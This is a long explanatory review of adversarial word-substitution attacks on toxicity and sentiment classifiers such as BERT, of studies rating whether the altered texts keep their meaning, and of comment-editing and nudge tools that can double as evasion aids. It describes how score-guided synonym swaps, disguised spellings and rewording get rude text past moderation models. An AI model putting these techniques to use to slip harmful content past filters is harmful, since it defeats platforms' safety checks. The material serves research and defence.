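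Grammar checkers catch some of the errors that attacks introduce. LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples, which contain phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick". But it also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

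### Why the programs propose opposites

Opposites such as "good" and "bad" lie close together in an ordinary word embedding because they appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) found that in GloVe, a widely used embedding, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

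Their remedy, counter-fitting, produced the kind of embedding that TextFooler uses. It takes lists of known synonyms and opposites and shifts the words' positions to reduce a penalty. Let the distance *d* between two words be 1 minus their cosine similarity. Each pair of synonyms adds *d* to the penalty, and each pair of opposites adds

max(0, 1 − *d*).

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a similarity of 0.7 (an invented figure), *d* is 0.3 and the pair adds a penalty of 0.7. The penalty reaches zero only when the similarity has fallen to 0. Another term penalises moving words away from their old neighbours, to preserve the shape of the rest of the embedding. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

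Masked language models are not adjusted to separate words from their opposites, as counter-fitted embeddings are. Chiang and Lee examined each method's 30 best candidates for every word that TextFooler had replaced in a collection of news stories. BERT, a masked language model, produced about one opposite per 17 lists of candidates when the original word was hidden and one per 11 when it was visible. The counter-fitted embedding produced almost none.

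Opposites change the meaning most, but most of the bad candidates are unrelated words. Even with the counter-fitted embedding, WordNet lists on average only 1.2 of the 30 candidates as synonyms of the original word in any sense. About 27 were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the word. This standard is strict, because two words can be interchangeable in a sentence without WordNet listing them as synonyms, and nobody rated the 27 by hand.

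WordNet's synonyms often belong to the wrong sense of a word, like "broke" for "poor" in the restaurant example. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news stories, only about 20% matched the sense of the original word.

The sentence-similarity filter should reject such candidates, but it mostly doesn't. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity scores were about as high as with synonyms. When they substituted random common words in as many as ten places, the similarity was still roughly 0.8, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. The encoder produces similar vectors for any two texts that share most of their words.

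### How many altered texts fail

Published estimates of the share of bad examples run from 8% to 99%, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, had two people label a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews. The labels of the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. When asked whether the two versions were similar, the raters gave an average score of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues think "similar" is the wrong word to use, because people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Ten workers judged each of 100 altered texts per attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, which is close to "not sure" and below their proposed minimum of 4.

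The high figure comes from *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which tested four attacks on news stories and Yelp reviews. For each attack, 100 replacements were each shown to five crowdworkers, with the change highlighted in a few words of context. The crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning, and it counted as valid if its average rating was above 5, "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's were valid.

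An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if all of them were valid. If a share *q* of replacements is valid, they estimated the chance that a text with *i* replacements is valid as *q*^*i*. With *q* = 0.24, that is 24% for one replacement, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of replacements in each attack, they estimated that between 1% and 4% of successful attacks were valid, so 96% to 99% did not preserve meaning.

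The multiplication assumes that replacements succeed or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate generous, since readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But good replacements may cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms, and then more texts would pass than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all good or all bad, 24% of texts would pass regardless of how many words were replaced.

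More importantly for moderation, a text can fail this test and still keep its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to mark reviews as positive or negative. Each person read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. The table shows their results beside those of Hauser and colleagues.

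| Attack | Replacements that preserved the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that readers labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| Unaltered texts | not tested | 88.8% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but their figures differ widely. TextFooler's examples distort the meaning but mostly keep the label, while readers did little better than chance at labelling BAE's examples. Across all nine attacks in the survey, readers mislabelled 28% of altered texts and 11% of unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. The survey covered only short reviews, and sentiment is easier to judge than whether a comment breaks a platform's rules.

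Hauser and colleagues also tried a simple defence. On news stories, the words that TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements 18 times, which suggests that BERT was failing on unfamiliar wording. So they trained it on extra copies of each text in which random neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding replaced up to 40% of the words. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews. They then had the system make eight randomly reworded versions of each incoming text and add up the scores. That brought the success rate below 5% on both datasets and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by less than one point. However, they generated the attacks against the model before adding the rewording step. They leave open whether an attacker who could query the complete system would do better.

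### What stricter constraints do to success rates

After each replacement, TextFooler's sentence filter compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large change in meaning. When Hauser and colleagues made the filter compare with the original at the same threshold, the attack's success rate dropped from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

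Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 (they report TextFooler's original setting as 0.5, but the TextFooler paper gives 0.7), required a sentence similarity of 0.98 as measured by a different encoder, and added a grammar check with LanguageTool. They did not change the search method.

| Reviews | Meaning score out of 5, before and after | Success rate before | Success rate after | After, without the word threshold |
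|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold does most of the work. Removing the grammar checker instead raised the success rates by about one point or less.

These low figures are probably too low. Raters in the Hauser study accepted some replacements with similarities well below 0.9, so the strict version discards some valid examples. Many of those it keeps alter only the form of a word. One changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", which changed BERT's decision although nobody would read it as praise. BERT does have real failures of this kind, but far fewer than TextFooler's headline rates imply.

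### Whether an evader needs to write well

Readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the unaltered ones. Most of the altered reviews therefore fail if adversarial examples must avoid suspicion. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that evaders often don't need to avoid it. Someone posting an insult wants it to pass the filter and wants the target to understand it, and clumsy grammar or odd spelling prevents neither. They therefore rank fooling the classifier, preserving the hostile meaning and using few queries above keeping changes small and prose fluent.

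The argument is weaker where the evader must also deceive the reader. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they look natural. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) add fake reviews and phishing emails to these cases, because security courses teach people to look for bad writing. They also object to yes-or-no ratings of suspicion, because "gaced" for "graced" could pass as a typo, while a review containing "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike" looks much odder. They had people rate suspicion on a graded scale instead.

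Sources also disagree about the quality that training examples need. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts invalid words and broken syntax only when the purpose is to strengthen a model, whereas Chen and colleagues want higher quality for training than for attack. For a toxicity model, a correct label matters more than fluency, because people evading moderation also post badly spelled insults, while a wrong label teaches the model an error even if the sentence is fluent. A team hardening such a model can therefore drop the grammar and suspicion tests and check only that the label is still correct, but it needs all of these tests for phishing or fake reviews.

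### A rating procedure

The studies above supply most of the parts of a workable check:

1. Draw 100 texts at random from all those on which the attack succeeded, and mix in 100 unaltered texts. Let no rater see two versions of the same text. The unaltered texts show how often readers reject the recorded label anyway.
2. Add a few items with obvious answers and exclude raters who get them wrong. In Hauser and colleagues' trial run, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good" without changing the meaning, so the researchers added a warning to the instructions.
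3. Have five people label each text by the platform's written rules, with "can't tell" as an option. Hide the original, the recorded label and the classifier's decision. A rater who has just read "stupid" may judge "daft" more harshly.
4. Keep an altered text if at least four of the five choose the original's true label. If at least four agree on another label, it is a counterfactual edit and can go into the training data under the new label. Discard the rest.
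5. Where the exact meaning matters, as with factual claims, show both versions to different raters afterwards and require an average of at least 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning.

Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of rater pairs who agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Five raters form ten pairs. All ten agree on a unanimous text, six on a text that splits four to one, and four on a text that splits three to two. If 70 texts are unanimous, 20 split four to one and 10 split three to two, *P*ₒ is 0.70 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.86. With two labels used equally often, *P*ₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.72. By a common convention, anything above 0.6 is substantial agreement. If kappa is low on the unaltered texts too, the rules are probably unclear, and the team should fix them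 before blaming the attack.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 altered texts pass. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078,

so the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. The margin is widest, at just under 10 points, when half the texts pass, and halving it takes four times as many texts. If the attack's reported success rate was 85%, the corrected rate is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, with a range of about 61% to 75%. Even this may be too low, because the search stopped at the first text that changed the decision and might have found a valid one had it continued.

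Rating a sample shows roughly how many of the altered texts are bad, but not which ones. If 5,000 altered texts are waiting to go into the training data, roughly 600 to 1,400 of them would fail the test. The team then has to either rate all 5,000 or tighten the constraints, run the attack again and draw a new sample. Even if all 100 texts in a sample pass, up to about 3% of the rest could still be bad.

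## How tools for editing flagged text work and what they share with attacks

Like attack programs, editing tools for people whose comments a platform has flagged use the classifier to look for wording it will accept. Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) built such a tool, *RECAST*, and had other people rate the comments edited with it.

They began by surveying 100 American social media users. Among those who had had a post removed, 52% said they often or always received feedback when a person removed it, and 36% said the same about removals by software. Some wanted a tool like autocorrect that would suggest other words.

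### How RECAST finds other words

RECAST works on top of a toxicity classifier, in this case a BERT model fine-tuned on 312,735 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that Jigsaw had used in a public competition. The author types a comment and sees its score on a scale from 0 to 100, which changes with every edit. To suggest edits, the tool goes through four steps:

1. It reads off the attention that the classifier gives each word. Attention is a set of weights inside models such as BERT that control how much each word influences the result. RECAST considers replacing only words with attention above 0.2.
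2. It collects up to 30 candidates for each of these words: the 10 nearest neighbours in an ordinary word embedding, GloVe, and the 20 words that a masked language model finds most likely in that position.
3. It scores each candidate on its own and in the comment. It keeps those that score below 0.4 alone and also lower the score of the whole comment.
4. It highlights the word if any candidates remain, and lists them when the author points at it. The author can pick one, delete the word or ignore the suggestion.

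Researchers disagree about how well attention explains a model's decisions. Wright and colleagues therefore compared it with a method based on gradients, using 50 comments in which they had marked the toxic words. The two methods matched their marks about equally well, with overlaps of 0.87 and 0.86. The gradient method took nearly two seconds, which is too slow for someone who is typing, while attention took a tenth of a second.

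| | TextFooler | RECAST |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the words that matter | Deletes each word and measures how far the score falls | Reads the classifier's attention weights |
| Source of replacements | 50 neighbours in an embedding adjusted for synonyms | 10 neighbours in an ordinary embedding and 20 words from a masked language model |
| Automatic checks on meaning | Part of speech and sentence similarity | None |
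| Use of the score | Prefers a candidate that changes the decision, otherwise the one that lowers the score most | Drops candidates that score 0.4 or more alone or don't lower the comment's score |
| Who chooses | The program | The author |
| When the search ends | When the decision changes or the words run out | When the author is satisfied |

The attack checks more strictly whether the meaning is preserved, because no person looks at its output before it counts as a success. RECAST leaves that judgement to the author of the text.

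The earlier toy classifier, which adds up fixed word weights, gives "Your argument is stupid" a score of 0.88. Suppose RECAST finds four possible replacements for "stupid". "Daft" has a weight of 0.9, as before. "Childish" has a weight of −0.5 because it appeared mostly in harmless remarks in the training comments. "Mistaken" has a weight of −0.6, and "clever" has −1.0.

| Replacement | Score alone | Score of the comment | Does RECAST suggest it? |
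|---|---|---|---|
| daft | 0.71 | 0.67 | No |
| childish | 0.38 | 0.33 | Yes |
| mistaken | 0.35 | 0.31 | Yes |
| clever | 0.27 | 0.23 | Yes |

The 0.4 limit blocks "daft", even though the comment would have passed a platform threshold of 0.8. It can't block "childish", because the classifier wrongly treats that word as harmless. "Clever" gets the best score but reverses the author's meaning. Ordinary embeddings often supply such opposites.

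Wright and colleagues acknowledge that RECAST works much like programs that generate adversarial examples, and that people could use it to get toxic comments past a filter. They reply that such people already do this by trial and error, and that the tool does not help with explicit hate speech. It is meant to let everyone else see how the classifier treats them. *RECAST* (Wright, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version, tested on 18 people, that turned up a harmless sentence in African American English scoring 92 out of 100 for toxicity.

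### What happened to the comments

In the first evaluation of the 2021 version, 50 people each edited four toxic comments in a plain text editor, watched a video about RECAST and then edited four more with it. Of the participants, 78% found the tool easy to use, 70% found it helpful for making a comment less toxic and 80% thought it helped them understand what the classifier flagged as toxic. Several noticed that the classifier's scores depended more on single words than on meaning. One participant tried an affectionate sentence containing a swear word, which scored 100% for toxicity, and then a wish that somebody would not wake up tomorrow, which scored 2%.

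For the second evaluation, Wright and colleagues recruited 1,458 other people. Each saw an original comment and two edited versions, one made with RECAST and one without, and did not know which was which. Three people rated each set.

| | Edited without RECAST | Edited with RECAST |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that the classifier still called toxic | 9.9% (±2.6) | 2.4% (±1.4) |
| Ratings that found the general meaning preserved | 60% (±2) | 60% (±2) |
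| Toxicity according to the raters | Lower on average | Higher on average |

People who used the tool were about a quarter as likely to leave a comment that the classifier labeled toxic, yet readers found their edits more toxic. Some edits must therefore have passed the classifier while still being rude, which makes them adversarial examples, although their writers were only doing what they had been asked to do.

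The tool's design may explain part of this. It encourages people to swap one word and leave the rest of an insult in place, and a low score gives them a reason to stop. Someone with a blank text editor has to reread the whole comment. Wright and colleagues also suggest that online discussion may become more toxic by human standards as people learn to write for classifiers, though one session of paid editing can't show such a trend.

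The paper also reports how closely the toxicity of an edit followed that of the original, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.15 with the tool and −0.03 without it. The researchers infer that RECAST made people less likely to worsen a mild comment but also less likely to improve a very toxic one much. The evidence is weak because the correlation with the tool reaches only *p* < 0.1, short of the usual 0.05, and for the one without it the paper prints a *p*-value above 1, which is impossible and presumably a misprint.

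The study has other limitations. The paper lists only nine comments for people to edit, one of them "It is not redundant. You are redundant." The participants were crowd workers who had not written the comments and had no stake in them. Everyone edited without the tool first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference. The margins of error are also too narrow. They correspond to about 500 edits in each condition, but 50 people editing four comments each produce only 200, so the analysis probably counted some edits more than once. With 200 edits, the margins would be about 4.1 and 2.1 points, and the classifier's two figures would still differ clearly. The classifier also dates from 2021, and a newer one might accept fewer rude rewordings.

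### The difference between an attack and an honest edit

An edit to a correctly flagged comment may change the classifier's decision, the comment's true label, both, or neither. The toy classifier flags "Your argument is stupid" at a threshold of 0.8, and the words "really" and "not" have a weight of 0. Here are four edits of that comment.

| | Still rude | No longer rude |
|---|---|---|
| **The comment now passes** | "Your argument is daft": an adversarial example | "Your argument is mistaken": a successful counterfactual edit |
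| **The classifier still flags it** | "Your argument is really stupid": a correct flag | "Your argument is not stupid": a wrong flag |

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call altered texts like the "daft" comment fickle, because the model changes its decision too easily. They call texts like "Your argument is not stupid" obstinate, because the model keeps its decision even though the meaning has changed. Evaders look for fickle examples, while an honest author can run into an obstinate one and find that the platform still rejects a comment that is now polite.

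Not everyone agrees that attacks and honest edits differ in any formal sense. The dispute concerns counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision by describing the smallest change that would have reversed it. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan would have been enough. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out, a program can find both such explanations and adversarial examples by choosing the *x′* that minimises

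*d*(*x*, *x′*) + λ *d′*(*f*(*x′*), *y*desired).

The first term measures how much the input has changed, and the second measures how far the classifier's output is from the one the user wants. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude from the shared formula that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is whether a person can make sense of the change, as an applicant can with a higher salary but not with a slightly brighter pixel. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ when those conditions don't hold.

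Freiesleben answers with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong. A program could still alter a 3 until the classifier called it a 9. The result would be a counterfactual, and the classifier would be correct because the picture really would show a 9. Since nobody could fool this classifier, it would have no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. In his account, an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A loan applicant who gets the loan by falsely reporting two extra pets fools the system without changing the facts, unlike one who actually earns more.

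This argument seems right, and it also resolves the awkward case of an author who rewords "I am a gay man" until Perspective stops flagging it. The reworded sentence isn't an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition, because the classifier now classifies it correctly.

Freiesleben also explains why a search for the smallest change so often produces a misclassified image. Training pictures cover a tiny part of all possible pictures, so the nearest picture that the classifier labels differently usually lies where it had little training data and is often wrong. Something similar seems to happen with text, since the replacements that TextFooler used on news stories were far rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. An editing tool that searches for a small change that gives a low score is likely to choose rare words too, even when its user is honest.

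### Why the score cannot tell them apart

RECAST, like any other tool that uses only the score, cannot distinguish edits that make a comment less rude from edits that only lower its score. In the toy example, "childish" lowers the comment's score to 0.33 and "mistaken" lowers it to 0.31, but the comment is still rude with "childish". Adversarial examples are possible because a classifier can give rude comments low scores in this way. Lowering the limit on a word's own score from 0.4 to 0.36 would separate these two words by luck, and "clever" would still pass.

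Measuring similarity to the original doesn't solve this. Both edits change one word and keep the subject of the sentence, so a sentence encoder would probably score them about equally close to the original. A good counterfactual edit also has to change part of the meaning, because it removes the insult and keeps the criticism, so a filter that required almost complete similarity would tend to reject polite rewordings along with bad ones.

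A second classifier can help when it makes different mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, synonym attacks made for one model often failed against another, so a second model would probably catch many rude synonyms. But misspellings transferred well, so a second model with the same weakness would miss them. When both models are wrong, only a human reader can supply the true label.

### From replacing words to rewriting posts

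Newer editing tools rewrite the comment themselves, a task researchers call detoxification. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* that this is the same task as generating a counterfactual, because the goal of both is a text close to the original that a classifier puts in another category. They sort existing programs into those that find and replace offending words and those that steer a language model as it writes a new version. Attacks divide in much the same way. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, while TREPAT uses a language model to rewrite phrases.

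Their own program finds the words that matter most to a toxicity classifier, hides them and has a masked language model propose replacements. A beam search then looks for the version that minimises

*c* = −[*p* − 0.3 × ½(1 − *s*)],

where *p* is the classifier's probability that the text is not toxic and *s* is the cosine similarity between the new text and the original. Take the toy comment again and suppose that *s* is 0.9 for "childish" and 0.8 for "mistaken". The values in the square brackets are 0.67 − 0.015 = 0.655 and 0.69 − 0.03 = 0.66, which is practically a tie. Even a rewrite with a similarity of 0 would lose only 0.15, so the classifier's opinion dominates the search.

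The program can also make unnecessary changes. In one of the paper's examples, it replaced a swear word with "hell" and changed "you" to "they". Bhan and colleagues therefore measure how much each change contributed to the new score, then run the search again with that information. This brought the texts closer to the originals by at most 4.8%, as measured by how many words stayed the same.

The change from "you" to "they" is also suspect because the classifier may treat "you" as a sign of an insult. If so, a program guided by the classifier's score can improve that score by changing the pronoun, without making the comment any kinder. A team could check its own classifier for this with paraphrases like those in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). The language model Sonnet reworded each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with instructions to keep the level of rudeness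 exactly the same.

Bhan and colleagues compared their program with three earlier detoxification programs on 1,644 toxic texts from three collections. They judged the results with a different toxicity classifier from the one that had guided the search. The ranges below cover the three collections, and the new program's figures come from the version guided by a BERT classifier.

| Program | Rewrites that the second classifier called non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
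|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92–98% | 66–76% |
| ParaGeDi | 90–92% | 71–78% |
| MaRCo | 70–82% | 65–75% |
| Counterfactual program | 83–95% | 85–90% |

The counterfactual program stays closest to the original text but leaves more toxicity than CondBERT, which changes much more. In its worst result on any collection, the second classifier still classified 17% of its rewrites as toxic. The search may have failed for some of these, and others probably fooled only the classifier guiding it.

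Five people also ranked the four programs' rewrites of 20 texts from each collection by toxicity. They judged CondBERT's the least toxic in two of the three collections, which agrees with the automatic scores. But a platform would need to know how many of the rewrites readers would still call toxic, and a ranking doesn't show that.

Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest user could run a detoxification program as an attack generator, keeping the versions that a classifier wrongly accepts. Someone could also study the program's suggestions to work out which rules a platform applies. Their program also depends on the classifier that guides it. If that classifier is reliable only on its own training data, it will label some toxic text as clean.

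### Rewriting in the author's own style

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeMod*, wanted rewrites that would sound like the person who had asked for them. Their tool, built for the Chinese social network Weibo, uses ChatGPT to say whether a draft is toxic, mark the offending words and explain the problem. It can also simulate how a chosen reader, such as a friend or parent, might respond. If the author asks for a rewrite, DeMod proceeds as follows:

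1. It takes harmless posts from the author's own history and makes toxic versions of them. To do so, it finds the words that contribute most to a classifier's decision and swaps each for the nearest word in a list of toxic ones, which the researchers had drawn from 968,503 Weibo posts.
2. It reverses each pair, so that the toxic version comes first, and gives several pairs to ChatGPT as examples of how this author would put things politely. ChatGPT then rewrites the new draft.
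3. It runs its detector on the result and asks for another rewrite if the detector still objects.

For the first step, the researchers adapted RECAST's word swaps and ran them in the opposite direction. As in an attack, the program finds influential words and looks for close neighbours that push the score the other way, but here the true label is supposed to change with the score.

DeMod rewrote 3,211 Weibo posts that people had labelled toxic, and 170 were still classed as toxic afterwards, a fall of about 95%. The study's design suggests that DeMod's own detector produced the second count. If so, part of the fall may come from switching from human labels to the detector's. On a larger set that included these posts, the detector's labels matched the human ones only 73.5% of the time, although this was much better than Perspective's 52.5%.

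Thirty-five Weibo users then tried DeMod for a week, each asking for about four or five rewrites on average. Over 65% rated the rewrites well for removing toxicity and keeping the meaning, but seven said they would not accept them. Some complained that a rewrite had made a critical post neutral or even positive. The sample was probably friendly, since 28 of the users had already taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. Thirty-three of the 35 also rated the detector accurate, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to how often such a tool is right.

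### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have also complained that rewriting loses criticism. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), a language model rewrote 35 toxic sentences from reviews of scientific papers, and the researchers judged 28 of the results favourable. One of the others described a paper's "incremental novelty" as a positive aspect, though reviewers normally mean it as a criticism. The researchers advise against rewriting remarks that are merely unhelpful, because a model that hasn't read the paper can't supply the missing detail. They recommend that the model remind the reviewer to add it instead.

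In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), researchers instructed the Chinese model Qwen-Max to replace only the toxic words and keep the emotional tone, then had people check every draft. The checkers accepted 482 drafts unchanged and corrected 1,085, so more than two-thirds of the usable drafts needed correction. They discarded another 2,856 because the texts were too toxic, and found 709 that had not been toxic originally. An editing tool therefore could not have helped with more than half of this collection.

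Other results look better, but they depend on what the researchers measured. In *AraDetox* (2026), human evaluators found that GPT and Gemini models preserved the meaning of Arabic posts in 86% to 93% of rewrites. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that rewrites harsh comments on programmers' code. Its model scored 95% for removing the toxic style but only 67% for preserving content, and just ten developers tried the extension. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) recommends monitoring such systems for under-correction and over-correction. Under-correction leaves the insult in place, so a rewrite that passes the classifier may be an adversarial example. Over-correction removes the author's opinion along with the insult, and a classifier that checks only for toxicity will count the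 rewrite as a success.

Tools differ in who decides whether a message is changed. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a tool for programmers' forums that explains the offence and suggests milder versions. The writer can still submit the original, but the tool then alerts the moderators. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced a system that edits game chat automatically, turning "Hurry tf up!" into "Hurry up!", for example. The system notifies everyone in the chat, and the sender's original message still counts as a violation.

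*HateBuffer* (2025) rewrites hate speech for the moderators who review it, and lets them open the original wording whenever they want. It reverses the usual aim of an editing tool, because it should make the text easier to read while the moderator still makes the decision the original deserves. In a simulated moderation task with 80 participants, those using the tool rated the comments as less severe, but their decisions were no less accurate and they caught slightly more of the hateful comments. The tool didn't achieve its main purpose, since its users felt no better and no less tired than people who read the unaltered comments.

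## Offering editing help without teaching evasion

RECAST and DeMod give authors a lot of information about how a classifier responds to their text, but a platform could give them much less. The table lists five levels of disclosure for the comment "Your argument is stupid", which the toy classifier flags with a score of 0.88.

| What the author sees | Example | What an honest author gains | What an evader learns |
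|---|---|---|---|
| A general prompt | "Do you want to review this before posting?" | A moment to cool down | That the draft scored above the threshold |
| The rule broken | "We don't allow insults" | A reason, which they can act on or dispute | What kind of content the platform looks for |
| The words responsible | "stupid" underlined | A place to start, or evidence that the flag is wrong | Which word to disguise |
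| A live score | 0.88, changing as they type | A way to check each revision | How far each change lowers the score |
| A suggested rewrite | "Your argument is mistaken" | A finished alternative | Wording that passes, which may still be rude |

The order of the last two is debatable, because a live score lets an evader test as many texts as they like, while a single suggested rewrite reveals only one acceptable text.

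### What people did when prompted

Twitter tested the first level in a six-week randomised experiment in early 2021 (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). It covered 219,052 users who had written at least one reply that Twitter's classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model, scored as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt, at most twice a day, when they tried to send such a reply. They could then edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged.

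People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, withdrew 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 of the revised replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. In 23 of the 60, the person had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 they had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. By these figures, about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply and about 4% to a reply with a disguised swear word.

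Over the whole experiment, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and their total number of replies did not fall. But Twitter counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, so it would have counted a reply as inoffensive if a disguised swear word got past the classifier. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the drop. The prompted group sent about 44,000 fewer offensive replies than it would have at the control group's rate. It wrote 212,848 replies that qualified for a prompt, and if 4% of those ended up disguised, they would account for about 8,400, or a fifth of the drop. The calculation leaves out anyone who learned from the first prompt and disguised their later replies from the start.

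OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news sites, had begun a similar experiment in May 2020, using Perspective. It covered about 400,000 comments by 50,000 users, according to Simon in *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions*. Some of its messages were slightly more specific than Twitter's and asked people to remove inappropriate language. Users could post the comment anyway, but then risked having it rejected.

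Simon's article lists tricking the automated system as one type of edit but gives no figure for it. According to a WIRED report reposted by Quiziosity (2020), about half of the people who edited their comment removed or replaced the offensive part or rewrote the whole comment, and about a quarter changed the spelling or spacing of a word to get round the filter. OpenWeb later extended the feature to 41 publishers, where 1.9 million comments triggered a message in January 2021, as Lang reports in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to "Nudges"*.

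| | Twitter, 2021 | OpenWeb, 2020 | OpenWeb, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 22% | 34% | 33% |
| Withdrew | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| Posted unchanged, at once or on a second try | 69% | 54% | 46% |
| Share of edits that disguised a word | 18% | About 25% | Not reported |

Twitter's figures in the first three rows are shares of prompts, and OpenWeb's are shares of users. The two experiments found similar kinds of edits. Excluding 23 edits that changed nothing, 48% of Twitter's edits made the reply milder and 23% disguised a word, compared with half and a quarter at OpenWeb. OpenWeb's half refers to the type of edit, and the resulting comments weren't necessarily polite. In one of its examples, the commenter replaced a string of insults with "you're headed to hell".

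Reddit's Post Guidance shows users which rule their draft breaks and can block the post until it complies. Volunteer moderators write the rules as text patterns, such as one requiring every title to end with a question mark. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, followed 97,616 people who started a post in one of 33 communities in summer 2023, half of them with the feature switched on. Those with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts (46,522 against 53,500), but more of their posts survived moderation (24,527 against 23,268). AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic removal tool, took down 35% fewer of their contributions.

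However, the feature did not reduce removals by human moderators. Among people who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more from those who had the feature. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users saw which rule they had broken and changed the post just enough to get it past AutoModerator, whose rules are often similar. This is plausible, but honest authors who fixed one problem but overlooked another would also raise the figure. The feature also discouraged some people from posting, so the submitters in the two groups may have differed. The researchers would have needed to compare drafts with finished posts to count attempts at evasion.

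ConvoWizard, a browser extension for the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView, offers something close to a live score. Its model estimates how likely a conversation is to turn uncivil. Every five seconds it rescores the user's draft and shows the result as a shade of red or green. In *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022), 47 people completed a month with the tool and 14 completed a two-month randomised phase. In tense conversations, users spent 9% longer on a reply when they could see the warnings. The estimated risk tended to fall slightly as they wrote with warnings and to rise slightly without them.

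That estimate came from the same model that coloured the warnings, so it can't show whether replies became kinder or only scored better. The users' accounts suggest they wrote both kinds. One said the tool "made me rethink what I type". Another "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange", and a third avoided certain words, including "you", whether or not the reply was confrontational.

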